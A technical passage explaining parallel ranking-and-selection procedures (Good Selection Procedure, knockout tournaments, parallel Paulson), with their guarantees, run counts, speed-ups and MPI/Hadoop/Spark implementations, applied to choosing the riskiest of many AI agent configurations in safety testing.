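Luo and colleagues first tested both procedures on a simulated parallel computer, which let them control run durations exactly but left out the time the master spends on comparisons. They used 1,000 candidates whose results were normally distributed with a variance of 1. Every other candidate was exactly δ = 0.25 worse than the best, and n₀ was 16. Run durations were exponentially distributed. They set the target probability of correct selection at 95% and repeated each test 1,000 times.

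With four workers and run durations unrelated to results, vector filling used about 353,000 runs and selected the best candidate 99.9% of the time, while the asymptotic procedure used about 179,000 runs and selected it 98.6% of the time. The run totals hardly changed with 48 or 96 workers. Across all settings, the asymptotic procedure selected the best candidate at least 97.8% of the time, so it exceeded the target despite its weaker guarantee.

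The asymptotic procedure uses about half as many runs as vector filling, but little of that saving seems to come from not waiting for slow runs. Nearly all of it seems to come from treating the estimated variances as if they were exact, which allows a smaller constant. With 1,000 candidates and 16 first runs, the Kim–Nelson constant c in vector filling is 36.2, while the asymptotic procedure uses 2a, or 18.4. The ratio of these constants is 1.97, the same as the ratio of the total runs. A larger first sample would narrow the gap.

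Luo and colleagues also tested correlations of 0.8 and −0.8 between the normal variables behind each run's result and duration, and found little effect. The test was mild because there were far more candidates than workers, so few candidates had several runs in progress at once. All candidates also had the same distribution of durations and the same correlation, so any bias would have affected them about equally and largely cancelled out when the master compared them. AI configurations could differ in this respect, if one scaffold leads to quick failures and another to slow ones, and the published tests do not cover that case.

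In a second set of tests, the candidates were more spread out, with 10% about δ behind the best, 20% about 2δ, 30% about 3δ and 40% about 4δ. Luo and colleagues ran only the asymptotic procedure, with 48 workers and run durations unrelated to results. The procedure exceeded the 95% target at every size from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates, and the total number of runs grew almost in proportion to the number of candidates.

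Later work on a different kind of procedure also suggests that strict ordering may matter little in practice. Avci, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Using Cache or Credit for Parallel Ranking and Selection*, studied procedures that use a formula to choose which candidate to run next. One of their two parallel versions, "caching", carefully controls the order in which results enter the calculation. The other, "credit", does not, but it performed as well in their experiments. They designed both for small and medium-sized problems on laptops and desktops, so this is weak evidence about thousands of candidates on a large cluster.

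### How much time the extra workers saved

Luo and colleagues also ran the asymptotic procedure on a 48-core server to solve a practical problem, choosing among 21,660 designs for a three-station production line. Two designs tie for the highest throughput, 5.776, and four more are within 0.005 of it. The tie violates the condition that the best design must lead by δ, so they counted any of the six as a correct selection. The procedure picked one of the six in all 100 repetitions at every number of workers.

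This problem was statistically easy. Of the roughly 243,000 runs the procedure used, 216,600 were the first ten runs of each candidate, so most candidates must have dropped out at or soon after the first comparison.

To estimate how much of the procedure can run in parallel, Luo and colleagues fitted Amdahl's law to the average times. This law divides a program into a share P that extra processors speed up and a remainder that they do not. With m workers the program runs

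1/((1 − P) + P/m)

times as fast as with one. The best fit was a fixed part of 40.4 minutes plus 332.9 minutes divided by the number of workers, which makes P equal to 89.2%.

| Workers | Measured time (minutes) | Time according to the fit (minutes) | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370.5 | 373.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 129.4 | 123.6 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 94.4 | 82.0 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 68.3 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 32 | 41.7 | 50.8 | 8.9 |
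| 48 | 34.2 | 47.3 | 10.8 |

The fit is rough. If 10.8% of the work could not run in parallel, the procedure could never run more than about 9.3 times as fast, yet 48 workers made it 10.8 times as fast. The fitted times are too short for 4 to 16 workers and too long for 32 and 48. The high R² Luo and colleagues report (at least 0.994) mostly reflects the large drop in time from one worker to four. So the 89.2% figure should not be used to predict the time on a larger machine.

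Even so, a speed-up of 10.8 on 48 workers wastes more than three quarters of the added capacity. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the part of the procedure that does not run in parallel, such as the comparisons on the master. Competition for memory may also have contributed. On a similar 48-processor server, Zhong and colleagues found that their procedure hardly got faster beyond 24 processors. When they spread 48 processors over two servers instead of one, the time fell from 18.0 to 12.8 seconds.

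Zhong and colleagues also measured how much time vector filling spends on comparisons. On the production-line problem with 3,249 candidates, it used 212,000 runs, the fewest of any procedure they tested. But it took 26 seconds, of which the master spent nearly 17 on comparisons, and the workers were busy only a third of the time. The fastest procedure took 17 seconds, although it used 404,000 runs.

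Each of those runs took about two milliseconds. If each run were a one-minute attempt by an AI agent, 17 seconds of comparisons would hardly matter, and the 192,000 runs that vector filling saved would have taken 3,200 hours of processor time.

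## How can elimination be spread over a thousand processors?

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. The 1,016,127 designs in the largest production-line problem form 516 billion pairs. If the master needed ten nanoseconds per pair, one round of comparisons would take almost an hour and a half. Meanwhile, 1,023 workers would be idle or running candidates that the master was about to eliminate. This could waste about 1,500 hours of processor time, twenty times as much as Ni and colleagues used to solve the entire problem. A procedure that stores a variance for every pair, as Kim–Nelson does, would also need about four terabytes of memory, while each machine in Ni and colleagues' cluster had 32 gigabytes.

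Most earlier parallel procedures used the workers only for the runs, while the master selected what to run next and made the comparisons. In Ni and colleagues' Good Selection Procedure, the workers also make most of the comparisons. The procedure also guarantees good selection when many candidates are almost as good as the best.

A safety team with 6,000 configurations could leave all the comparisons to the master. Comparing the 18 million pairs would take 0.2 seconds at the same speed, while 1,023 workers would need about six minutes to run a one-minute attempt on each configuration. For such a team, the guarantee and the handling of slow or failed machines matter more than dividing up the comparisons.

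### Comparing candidates in groups

With c workers and k candidates, each worker receives a group of about k/c candidates and compares them only with one another. In the largest problem, a group has about 993 candidates and 493,000 pairs, about a millionth of the pairs the master would have to compare alone. The workers compare their groups simultaneously.

The drawback is that a weak candidate may be grouped with other weak candidates and survive. Each worker therefore also compares its group with the leading candidates from other groups, so that most candidates are compared with at least one strong candidate. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with 50 candidates and five workers. Comparing every pair takes 1,225 comparisons. Comparing within groups of ten takes 225, and comparing every candidate with the leaders of the other four groups adds at most 200.

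With 1,023 groups, sharing leaders across groups would add about a million pairs to each worker's load. In practice, communication was the bigger problem, because passing on the leaders' results overloaded the master. Ni and colleagues solved this by having each worker use only the 20 best candidates from other groups.

Leaving out comparisons between groups cannot harm the best candidate, since fewer rivals can eliminate it. Leaving out rounds is riskier in the Kim–Nelson procedure, whose error calculation relies on the best candidate often eliminating a rival before the rival can have a lucky streak. A worker that first receives a shared candidate in round 8 has missed any eliminations in rounds 1 to 7. It would have to make those comparisons late, and the master would have to send it all the earlier results. Ni and colleagues avoid this with a stricter bound, which limits the chance that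 a rival ever gets far enough ahead of the best candidate to eliminate it, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

Other methods also reduce the number of comparisons. Zhong and Hong use a knockout tournament, and *Sample-Efficient "Clustering and Conquer" Procedures for Parallel Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2024) proposes putting correlated candidates on the same processor instead of assigning candidates at random.

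### Fixed batches in a preset order

Workers in the Good Selection Procedure report to the master once per batch of runs. They send only the batch average and a few other summary figures, so the message is no longer for 200 runs than for 20. If a message takes t seconds and a run takes u seconds, the master is busy for a share

ct/(βu)

of the time, where β is the average batch size. Ni and colleagues recommend choosing β so that this share is at most 5%.

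On their cluster, a message took between a millionth and a ten-thousandth of a second, and a run took about 0.36 milliseconds. With 1,024 processors and batches of 100 runs, the master would be busy 3% of the time if every message took the shortest time, but it could not keep up if every message took the longest. For an AI agent that needs a minute per attempt, the master would be busy less than 0.2% of the time, even if the workers reported every attempt separately.

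To avoid the bias towards quick runs, the size of each batch must not depend on how quickly its runs finish, and the master must use the batches in the order they started, as in vector filling. Each batch therefore carries a number that gives its place in that order.

Batch sizes can differ between candidates. The variance of the difference between two averages is σᵢ²/nᵢ + σⱼ²/nⱼ, where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of runs. If runs of the two candidates take Tᵢ and Tⱼ seconds, the total computing time is nᵢTᵢ + nⱼTⱼ. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when each candidate's number of runs is proportional to

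σ/√T.

The procedure uses estimates of the standard deviation and time, since the true values σ and T are unknown. If two candidates are equally noisy but one takes four times as long per run, the slower one gets half as many runs. If one configuration fails 10% of the time and takes a minute per attempt, while another fails 35% of the time and takes four minutes, the second gets about 20% fewer attempts but more than three times as much processor time.

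*High Performance Ranking and Selection*, the online supplement to the 2017 article by Ni, Ciocan and colleagues, gives the batch formula with S√T instead of S/√T. This contradicts the derivation and is probably a misprint, but anyone who programs the procedure from the supplement would give slow candidates too many runs.

### The Good Selection Procedure, stage by stage

The procedure has one optional stage and three required ones:

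- Stage 0 (optional): The workers run every candidate a few times, 20 in the main experiment, to measure how long a run takes. The master first shuffles the candidates, in case slow ones are next to each other in the list. The procedure then discards the results, because a run's result may be related to its duration.
- Stage 1: The master divides the candidates into groups that should take about equally long. The workers take n₀ new runs of each candidate, estimate its mean and variance, and make a first round of eliminations within their groups.
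- Stage 2: The master forms new groups from the survivors. The workers run further batches and eliminate candidates after each one, up to a maximum number of batches that the user has set beforehand.
- Stage 3: If more than one candidate is left, the survivors go through a Rinott stage. Each gets enough runs to reach the total that Rinott's rule requires, unless it already has more. The procedure selects the candidate with the highest average over Stages 1 to 3.

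In Stage 2, a free worker first checks whether the results of the next batch have arrived for every candidate in its group. If so, it makes the comparisons. If not, it runs a batch of the next candidate in the master's queue, which may belong to another worker's group. One worker can be comparing results from the third batch while others are still running the fourth. All workers have to wait for one another only at the end of each stage.

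Like asymptotic parallel selection, the elimination rule uses V, the estimated variance of the difference between two averages. Here the variance estimates come from Stage 1 and do not change, and the batch sizes are fixed, so the procedure can calculate in advance what V will be after the last batch. Call this value V*. Candidate i drops out if its average is behind that of j by more than

zV/√V*.

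At the last batch, this is z standard errors. If all batches have the same size, the rule amounts to a fixed lead in total score. On the graph used earlier for the Kim–Nelson procedure, the limits would be two horizontal lines instead of a triangle.

The factor z depends on k, n₀ and the accepted error. With 50 first runs and an error of 2.5% for the elimination stages, Ni and colleagues' formula gives a z of about 4.9 for 1,000 candidates, 5.4 for 6,000 and 6.8 for a million. The increase from 1,000 to a million candidates is about 40%. The 15% given earlier is too low because it uses their growth rate of k^(1/(n₀ − 1)), which comes from a rougher bound that is accurate only for sets far larger than any real one.

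Suppose 6,000 configurations each get 50 first runs, followed by up to ten batches of 100. One configuration fails 35% of the time and another fails 10% of the time. The second drops out once it has about 98 fewer failures than the first. It falls behind by an average of 25 failures per batch, so it will usually drop out after the fourth batch. A configuration with a failure rate only five percentage points below the leader's would probably survive all ten batches and enter the Rinott stage.

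The procedure stops eliminating early because two nearly equal candidates can take a very large number of runs to separate, and the user does not care which of them wins. The Rinott stage limits the number of runs, because its sample sizes depend on δ and the variances but not on how close the candidates are. Ni and colleagues suggest limiting repeated elimination to 20% of the runs that Rinott's rule would require. They used ten batches of 100 runs on average, or five of 200.

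### What the theorem promises

The theorem guarantees good selection with probability at least 1 − α if each candidate's results are normally distributed and all runs are independent. The user splits α into two parts, usually 2.5% each. The first, α₁, is the accepted chance that the best candidate is eliminated in Stage 1 or 2. The second, α₂, is the accepted chance of a bad choice among the survivors.

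The proof first compares the best candidate with one rival. The hardest case is a tie, in which the best candidate's lead is a random path with no trend. By the reflection principle, the chance that such a path drops below a given level before the last batch is twice the chance that it ends below that level. Ni and colleagues set z so that the chance of such a drop, averaged over the possible errors in the variance estimates, is 1 − (1 − α₁)^(1/(k − 1)) for each rival.

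The comparisons with different rivals all use the best candidate's results, so an unlucky streak hurts it in all of them at once. An inequality that Ajit Tamhane published in 1977 shows that, with this kind of dependence, the candidate's chance of surviving every comparison is at least the product of the separate chances, which is 1 − α₁.

For the Rinott stage, the proof uses a stronger form of Rinott's result. With probability at least 1 − α₂, sampling error does not raise any candidate's average relative to the best candidate's by δ or more. So if the best candidate is among the survivors and another finishes with a higher average, that other candidate's true mean is less than δ below the best. The whole procedure can fail only if one of the two parts fails, so its error probability is at most α₁ + α₂.

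In the last stage, the 2015 version chooses Rinott's constant h according to the number of survivors. The later proof in the supplement assumes that all k candidates take part in the Rinott stage, which requires the larger h for k candidates. With 100 survivors out of 6,000, programming the stage with the larger h would raise the final sample sizes by more than half.

The proof does not require the best candidate to lead by δ. With δ = 0.1, a guarantee of correct selection would not have applied to the million-candidate problem, while the Good Selection Procedure's guarantee covers selecting any one of the 97 designs within 0.1 of the best. A safety team could usually accept such a result, since two configurations with nearly the same failure rate are about equally urgent to fix, but the team would learn about only one of them.

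When failures are rare, large batches do not fully make up for results that are far from normally distributed, because the variance estimates come from the individual runs in Stage 1. If a configuration has no failures in its first 50 attempts, its estimated variance is zero, so its batch size is zero and Rinott's rule also gives it no more runs. A configuration with a true failure rate of 5% has an 8% chance of having no failures in those attempts. If it were the riskiest, with every other configuration below 4% and δ at 1 percentage point, that chance alone would exceed the 5% error that the theorem allows. The team could set a minimum for the variance estimates or take a larger first sample.

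### Performance against two older procedures

Ni and colleagues compared the procedure with two others on the production-line problem. One was their sequential procedure from 2013, which eliminates candidates until one is left and guarantees only correct selection. The other was a parallel version of the two-stage procedure from 2001, the single-screening method in the earlier comparison of runs per candidate. All three started with 50 runs per candidate. They ran the smaller problems on 64 processors and the largest on 1,024.

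| Candidates | δ | Good Selection Procedure | 2013 sequential procedure | Two-stage procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,249 | 0.01 | 14 s, 2.3 million runs | 14 s, 2.5 million | 120 s, 13 million |
| 3,249 | 0.1 | 3.4 s, 0.57 million | 2.6 s, 0.44 million | 3.4 s, 0.48 million |
| 57,624 | 0.01 | 720 s, 130 million | 520 s, 89 million | 11,000 s, 1.6 billion |
| 57,624 | 0.1 | 60 s, 10 million | 71 s, 12 million | 150 s, 23 million |
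| 1,016,127 | 0.1 | 260 s, 320 million | 1,000 s, 430 million | 1,400 s, 1.9 billion |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The two-stage procedure is clearly much worse at δ = 0.01, and it is also clearly worse on the largest problem.

The Good Selection Procedure lost most clearly with 57,624 candidates and δ = 0.01, where it needed almost 50% more runs than the sequential procedure. In *A Comparison of Two Parallel Ranking and Selection Procedures*, Ni, Henderson and Hunter (2014) had already worked out how the number of runs the older procedures need depends on δ. The sequential procedure needs a number of runs proportional to 1/δ to eliminate a clearly inferior candidate. The two-stage procedure needs a number proportional to 1/δ² for any candidate that survives its single round of elimination.

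The Good Selection Procedure behaves like the sequential one until its last batch and like the two-stage one afterwards. With δ = 0.01, a variance of 1 and an h of about 5, Rinott's rule requires 250,000 runs of every survivor. A few hundred survivors would account for most of the 130 million. The user could allow more batches before the Rinott stage, but the best number depends on how the candidates' means are spread, which nobody knows beforehand.

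On the largest problem, the sequential procedure took almost four times as long as the Good Selection Procedure, although it needed only a third more runs. The difference in time is probably due more to the settings and the communication between processors than to the procedures themselves. In their 2014 tests, Ni and colleagues ran the sequential procedure on the same problem, also with 1,024 processors, but with a larger first sample and larger batches. It used 720 million runs and took 324 seconds. The Good Selection Procedure's time of 260 seconds is 20% less than that.

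These tests measured how much computation the procedures used and did not check how often they selected a good candidate. In the 2014 paper, Ni and colleagues explain that estimating this would require repeating a computationally demanding experiment many times, and they rely on the proofs and on earlier tests with small problems. Hong and colleagues observe that a sequential procedure such as Paulson's often gives the same guarantee with fewer runs than a hybrid of elimination and a Rinott stage.

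### Busy processors and failed machines

Ni and colleagues programmed the procedure in two ways. The first used the Message-Passing Interface (MPI), a standard for programs in which every processor has its own memory and the programmer specifies each message. The second used Hadoop MapReduce, a large-scale data-processing system that handles all communication automatically. A Hadoop program alternates between a "map" phase, which here carries out the runs, and a "reduce" phase, which makes the comparisons.

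They measured utilization, the share of the available processor time that goes into runs. Ni, Ciocan and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Message Passing Interface and MapReduce for Large-Scale Parallel Ranking and Selection*, report these results for δ = 0.1, without the timing runs of Stage 0:

| Candidates | Average batch size | MPI: time | MPI: utilization | Hadoop: time | Hadoop: utilization |
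|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,249 | 100 | 3.0 s | 94% | 458 s | 1.2% |
| 3,249 | 200 | 4.1 s | 95% | 277 s | 2.3% |
| 57,624 | 100 | 53 s | 98% | 545 s | 15% |
| 57,624 | 200 | 75 s | 98% | 406 s | 27% |
| 1,016,127 | 100 | 123 s | 91% | 1,250 s | 12% |
| 1,016,127 | 200 | 141 s | 97% | 812 s | 23% |

MPI solved the largest problem in 123 seconds in this test, compared with 260 seconds in the earlier one, with about the same number of runs. At 0.36 milliseconds per run, the processors in the earlier test must have been busy less than half the time. Leaving out the timing runs saves only a few seconds, so the speedup more likely came from the limit of 20 shared candidates, if the earlier test did not yet use it.

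Hadoop is slower mainly because each phase must finish before the next can start. Between phases it sorts the results, sends them to the right processors and writes them to disk. With an average batch size of 200, the procedure takes 15 map-and-reduce steps: three for Stage 1, ten for Stage 2 and two for Stage 3. With an average of 100, Stage 2 has twice as many batches, so there should be about 25 steps. On the smallest problem, a step averages about 18 seconds in both cases, although the runs themselves would have kept the 64 processors busy for only about five or six seconds in total.

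A fixed delay of 18 seconds would hardly matter in tests of AI agents, where a batch of 100 one-minute attempts for each of 6,000 configurations would take 1,000 workers ten hours. Waiting for the slowest worker could waste more time. Ni and colleagues tested this by giving runs random durations, with occasional very long ones, and found almost no change in either version. Each processor had at least 50 candidates with about 200 runs each, so the long and short runs averaged out. In the AI tests, each worker would have only six configurations, and some configurations might be slow on every attempt. A program that waits for all workers after each batch would then leave many of them idle.

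Hadoop is slower, but it can continue when a machine fails. Its master regularly checks whether the workers are responding and gives a failed worker's tasks to another. It also stores copies of the data on several machines. The MPI version has no such protection, so if one processor fails, the whole program may crash and the user gets no interim results. Ni and colleagues never saw a failure on their cluster, but they expect failures on cheap cloud machines, where a provider may also interrupt a job to make room for a more urgent one.

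Failures matter more the longer a job takes. If each of 1,000 machines failed once every three years on average, there would be a failure about every 26 hours, which is unlikely to affect a two-minute job. But at five minutes per run, the 1.9 million runs estimated earlier for 6,000 AI configurations would take 1,000 machines almost a week, with about six failures in that time.

A team can protect against such failures without accepting Hadoop's delays. Ni and colleagues suggest that an MPI program could save its state at regular intervals and resume from the last copy. When every attempt takes minutes, saving each result as it arrives adds almost no overhead. For the 2017 article, they added a version in Spark, a newer system that recovers from failures but keeps most data in memory, and they call it a good compromise between MPI's efficiency and protection against failures. The Spark program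 has fewer than 400 lines, making it less than an eighth as long as the MPI version. *PyPRS*, a more recent open-source Python package, includes the Good Selection Procedure and three later parallel procedures.

Repeating lost runs can also affect the statistics. The Hadoop version stores each candidate's random-number generator with its data, so a repeated batch should reproduce the same random numbers and results. But an AI agent that works with live tools will often behave differently the second time. A failure is more likely to interrupt a long attempt, and Hadoop also restarts any task that exceeds a time limit. If the repeated attempt is shorter and the program keeps only that result, long attempts will be underrepresented. A configuration whose failures take a long time to develop would then look safer than it is.

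## Can a candidate win without being compared with every other?

The Good Selection Procedure compares the best candidate with only some of its rivals, but its error calculation allows for all k − 1 of them. As k grows, each comparison has to be more reliable and so takes more runs. Zhong and Hong avoided this by arranging the comparisons like a tennis tournament. The men's singles at the 2018 French Open had 128 players, but the champion had to beat only seven. A candidate with seven opponents has far fewer chances to lose through bad luck than one with 127, so each match can have a larger chance of error.

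### How the tournament works

The simplest version assumes that all candidates share a known variance σ². Each round has three steps:

1. Pair the remaining candidates at random. If their number is odd, one goes straight to the next round.
2. Play a match in each pair, using the Kim–Nelson procedure for two candidates. Both get one run at a time until one leads by enough to win. If the triangle closes first, the one with the higher average wins.
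3. Send the winners to the next round and drop the losers for good.

Each round removes about half of the candidates, so k candidates need log₂ k rounds, rounded up. That makes 13 rounds for 6,000 configurations and 20 for a million.

If the best candidate leads every rival by at least δ, it loses its match in round r with probability at most α/2^r. With α = 5%, that limit is 2.5% in the first round, 1.25% in the second, and so on. The limits add up to less than 5% for any number of rounds, so the best candidate wins the tournament with probability at least 95%, however the candidates are paired.

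The early rounds get the larger error probabilities because most of the matches take place there. Each match removes one candidate, so a tournament of k candidates has k − 1 matches, about half of them in the first round and a quarter in the second. A lenient first round saves runs in thousands of matches, while a strict final affects only two candidates. With 6,000 configurations, the final is allowed an error probability of only about 1 in 164,000. This is stricter than the 1 in 120,000 allowed for each comparison with the best configuration when all pairs are compared.

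### Why the cost per candidate stops growing

As before, a match takes at most 4aσ²/δ² runs of each candidate, where a is the logarithm of one divided by twice the permitted error. For an error of α/2^r, this gives

a = log(1/(2α)) + r log 2.

At α = 5%, a is 3.0 in the first round and rises by 0.7 in each later one. Meanwhile the number of candidates halves. Spread over all k original candidates, round r therefore costs at most

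(4σ²/δ²)[log(1/(2α)) + r log 2]/2^(r − 1)

runs per candidate. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, and 1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/8 + … adds up to 4. The sum over all rounds is thus at most

(4σ²/δ²)[2 log(1/(2α)) + 4 log 2],

which is about 7.4 × 4σ²/δ² at α = 5%. The number of candidates has dropped out of the formula. When the Kim–Nelson procedure compares all pairs, the corresponding figure is 9.2 for a thousand candidates and 16.1 for a million.

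Zhong and Hong's published bound is twice as large because they round k up to a power of two. Counting the matches exactly gives 7.4 for every k, plus at most two runs per candidate for rounding. If the permitted error were the same in all 13 rounds instead of halving, the figure for 6,000 configurations would be 9.7, and it would keep rising slowly with the number of rounds.

For the 6,000 configurations, with failure rates near 10% and δ at 5 percentage points, the bound is about 1,060 runs per configuration, or 6.4 million in total, compared with the all-pairs cap of 9.5 million. A configuration that loses in the first round needs at most about 430 runs, while the champion could need 13,400 over its 13 matches.

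If the variances are unknown, each match ignores earlier results and starts with a new first sample of n₀ runs per candidate. A candidate plays fewer than two matches on average, so this at most doubles the number of first runs. Zhong and Hong prove that the expected total number of runs still grows only in proportion to k if n₀ is at least 4 and the variances have an upper limit. The cap on the length of a match now grows by a factor of roughly 2^(2/(n₀ − 1)) per round, but this factor is less than 2 when n₀ is at least 4. Since the number of candidates halves each round, the cap on the total runs per round still falls.

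With 16 first runs, the sum is 19.5 on the scale of the earlier table of constants, compared with 14.8 when the variances are known. Estimating the variances therefore adds about a third to the tournament's runs in the worst case, whatever the value of k. In the all-pairs procedure, estimating them multiplied the cap by 3.5 at a million candidates.

Repeated first samples are a weakness when failures are rare. Suppose the riskiest configuration fails 10% of the time and its opponent 5%. If n₀ is 20, about 4% of matches have no failures in either first sample. Both variance estimates are then zero, and the match ends at once in a tie. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the riskiest configuration loses about 2% of its matches this way, already more than the 1.25% the second round allows. A first sample of 50 would nearly remove the problem.

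### Why all-pairs comparison still wins at moderate sizes

In Zhong and Hong's test, the Kim–Nelson procedure needed fewer runs than the tournament for up to 10,000 candidates, although the caps alone suggest that the tournament should need fewer from about 160 upwards. In a tournament, the candidates tied at δ below the best mostly face one another, and two equal candidates use about half of the cap, on average, before chance separates them. When every candidate faces the best one, as in the Kim–Nelson procedure, a candidate that is δ behind drops out after about a third of the cap. The Kim–Nelson procedure also picked the best candidate more often. Zhong and Hong attribute this to its use of all the results, whereas the tournament discards those from earlier rounds.

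Machine-learning researchers had already used similar designs. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) describes a knockout algorithm for problems where each measurement shows, with some error, which of two items is better. It finds a nearly best item with a number of comparisons proportional to the number of items. Median elimination, a bandit algorithm from 2002, also halves the candidates each round by dropping those with below-median averages. But as Zhong and Hong point out, finding the median means collecting all the averages in one place, which makes the algorithm awkward to run on many processors.

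### One small tournament per processor

A tournament is easy to divide among m processors, each of which receives k/m candidates and holds its own tournament among them. The processors exchange no messages until each has a local winner, and they can be in different rounds. Because a single processor handles each match from start to finish, the match's results arrive in the order the runs started, so quick runs gain no advantage. The tournament also makes only one comparison for every two runs.

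Zhong and Hong made two changes to this basic plan. The first was to put more than two candidates in each match. A match between two poor candidates with similar means can take many runs, even though it does not matter which one wins. A larger match is more likely to include a good candidate that eliminates the others quickly. The drawback is that the permitted error must cover several rivals. In a first-round match of 20, for example, the cap is twice as high as in a match of two. Zhong and Hong recommend fewer than 30 candidates per match for problems with up to 100,000 candidates, and 50 for larger ones.

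This helps less if nearly all candidates are equally poor. In the earlier example, 101 of the 6,000 configurations fail about 35% of the time and the rest fail 10% of the time. Only 29% of random groups of 20 would contain at least one of the 101. Comparing the configurations in the other groups would still take many runs because they hardly differ.

The second change replaces the last rounds of the tournament. Once each processor has a local winner, further rounds of matches would leave most processors idle. Instead, each processor runs its winner as many times as Rinott's rule requires, and the procedure selects the local winner with the highest average. This works well when each processor has many candidates. But 6,000 configurations on 1,000 processors would produce 1,000 local winners, each needing more than a thousand additional runs. With one candidate per processor, the tournament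 would become Rinott's procedure.

Playing each match on one processor also lets the candidates share their random inputs, a technique called common random numbers. For example, a production-line simulation could give two designs the same sequence of service times. A lucky sequence then helps both, so the difference between them is less noisy. If the two results have correlation ρ and the same variance σ², the variance of their difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ).

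Zhong and Hong tested this with candidates spread over 15 levels, δ apart, and the best one level above them. They set δ to 0.1 and the variance to 1, and the procedure estimated the variances from 20 first runs. The runs per candidate were:

| Candidates | No correlation | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 816 | 614 | 411 | 209 |
| 10,000 | 912 | 685 | 458 | 232 |
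| 1,000,000 | 916 | 688 | 461 | 233 |

The procedure picked the best candidate at least 98.7% of the time in every setting. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million hardly changed the number of runs per candidate, as the theory predicts, while a correlation of 0.75 cut it by three quarters. A safety team could get some of this reduction by giving both configurations in a match the same task instances, such as the same files and instructions. The correlation would depend on how much of the variation in failures comes from the tasks and how much from the models' randomness, which the team could measure in a pilot.

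### How it performed, and what good selection costs

Zhong and Hong compared several procedures on the production-line problem with 3,249 candidates, using a server with 48 processors. They used δ = 0.1 and 20 first runs, and repeated each test 100 times. The tournaments in the first two rows include both changes. The last row shows a simple tournament that decides every match after 45 runs of each candidate. The run totals and the shares of good selections come from the tests in Spark.

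| Procedure | Guarantee | Runs | Time in Spark | Time in Hadoop | Good selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Correct selection | 206,000 | 6.0 s | 68 s | 100% |
| Tournament, modified | Good selection | 902,000 | 40 s | 101 s | 100% |
| Good Selection Procedure | Good selection | 541,000 | 15 s | 852 s | 100% |
| Rinott's procedure | Good selection | 2,262,000 | 39 s | 101 s | 100% |
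| Tournament with 45 runs per match | None | 290,000 | 6.3 s | 70 s | 89% |

The tournament's advantage is greatest in Hadoop, where communication is slow. The fixed-length tournament used more runs than the sequential one and still made a bad selection in 11% of tests, so the sequential matches are worth using.

For the largest problem, with 1,016,127 candidates, Zhong and Hong rented 480 processors from Google. In Spark, the tournament used 323 million runs, took 624 seconds and cost $5.71, while the Good Selection Procedure used 696 million runs, took 1,254 seconds and cost $11.49. In Hadoop, the tournament cost $7 and the Good Selection Procedure cost $76.

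The comparison favours the tournament in several ways. The tournament used common random numbers, which the Good Selection Procedure cannot use. It also guarantees only correct selection, and that guarantee does not apply here because 97 designs are within δ of the best. The small first sample hurts the Good Selection Procedure too, because its constants grow faster with k when n₀ is small. In Ni and colleagues' test, with a first sample of 50 runs, the Good Selection Procedure needed 320 million runs for the same problem, about as many as the tournament.

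Good selection is particularly hard to guarantee in a tournament because small losses add up from round to round. As in the example from the first section, the best candidate can lose to a good one, which can then lose to one that is more than δ below the best. After 13 rounds, the winner could in principle be almost 13δ below the best.

Zhong and Hong therefore divide δ among the rounds. Round r gets δ(3/4)^r/3, and the last round gets whatever is left, so the shares add up to no more than δ. The first round gets δ/4, which multiplies the cap on a match by 16. In each later round, the smaller share of δ alone raises the cap by a factor of about 1.8. Because the field halves each round, this growth is just slow enough to keep the total proportional to k. At α = 5%, the published worst-case bound is about 167 times the one for correct selection. In the test with 3,249 candidates, the actual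 number of runs rose by a factor of 4.4 and was well above that of the Good Selection Procedure. Zhong and Hong did not test this version on the larger problems.

### Comparing everyone with a single leader

A parallel version of Paulson's 1964 procedure, published in 2022 by Zhong and colleagues, keeps the all-pairs rule but applies it without going through the pairs. In this procedure, candidate i drops out after t runs each if its total is behind that of some survivor j by more than

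b(Sᵢ² + Sⱼ²) − λt.

Here λ, usually δ/2, sets how fast the permitted lead shrinks, and b is a constant that depends on k, α, n₀ and δ. With λ = δ/2, the triangle is the one the Kim–Nelson procedure would use if its permitted error were halved, so it is only slightly wider than the procedure's usual triangle.

The procedure can avoid comparing every pair by moving all the terms for candidate i to one side of the inequality. Candidate i's optimistic score is its total plus bSᵢ², and its cautious score is its total minus bSᵢ². It drops out if its optimistic score is below some rival's cautious score plus λt. If any rival can eliminate it, the one with the highest cautious score can. The procedure therefore needs one pass through the list to find the candidate with the highest cautious score and another to compare the others with it. For a million candidates, this takes about two million steps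 per round instead of 516 billion.

For the 6,000 configurations, with δ at 5 points and 100 first runs, b is about 264. Suppose the leader fails 30% of the time and another configuration fails 10%. After 300 attempts each, the leader's cautious score is 90 − 56 = 34, and adding λt raises it to 41.5. The other configuration's optimistic score is 30 + 24 = 54, which is higher, so it stays in. After 400 attempts each, the leader's figure is 74 and the other configuration's is 64, so the other configuration drops out.

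The separation works only if the variance of the difference between two candidates is the sum of their individual variances. This rules out common random numbers, which would add a covariance term specific to each pair.

To reduce communication, the master divides the survivors into one group per worker in each round. Each worker runs every candidate in its group once and reports all the results together. With 6,000 configurations and 48 workers, assigning runs and collecting results takes 96 messages per round instead of 12,000. Zhong and colleagues measured the time saved with 57,624 candidates on four processors in two computers, where a message took 2.2 milliseconds. A round took 34 seconds with groups and 111 seconds with separate messages for each candidate. When all four processors were in one computer, both methods took 33 seconds.

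The drawback is that every worker waits for the slowest group. With AI agents, this waiting would probably take far more time than the messages, so handing out attempts one at a time would be better. Zhong and colleagues suggest timing both methods before the selection starts.

When there are no more survivors than workers, the procedure gives each survivor the maximum number of runs at once and picks the one with the highest average. This step is why it uses Paulson's procedure instead of Kim–Nelson, whose guarantee may fail if comparisons stop at a moment that depends on other candidates. Paulson's calculation, like the bound in the Good Selection Procedure, already allows for a rival's lucky streak at any time, so skipping comparisons doesn't weaken the guarantee.

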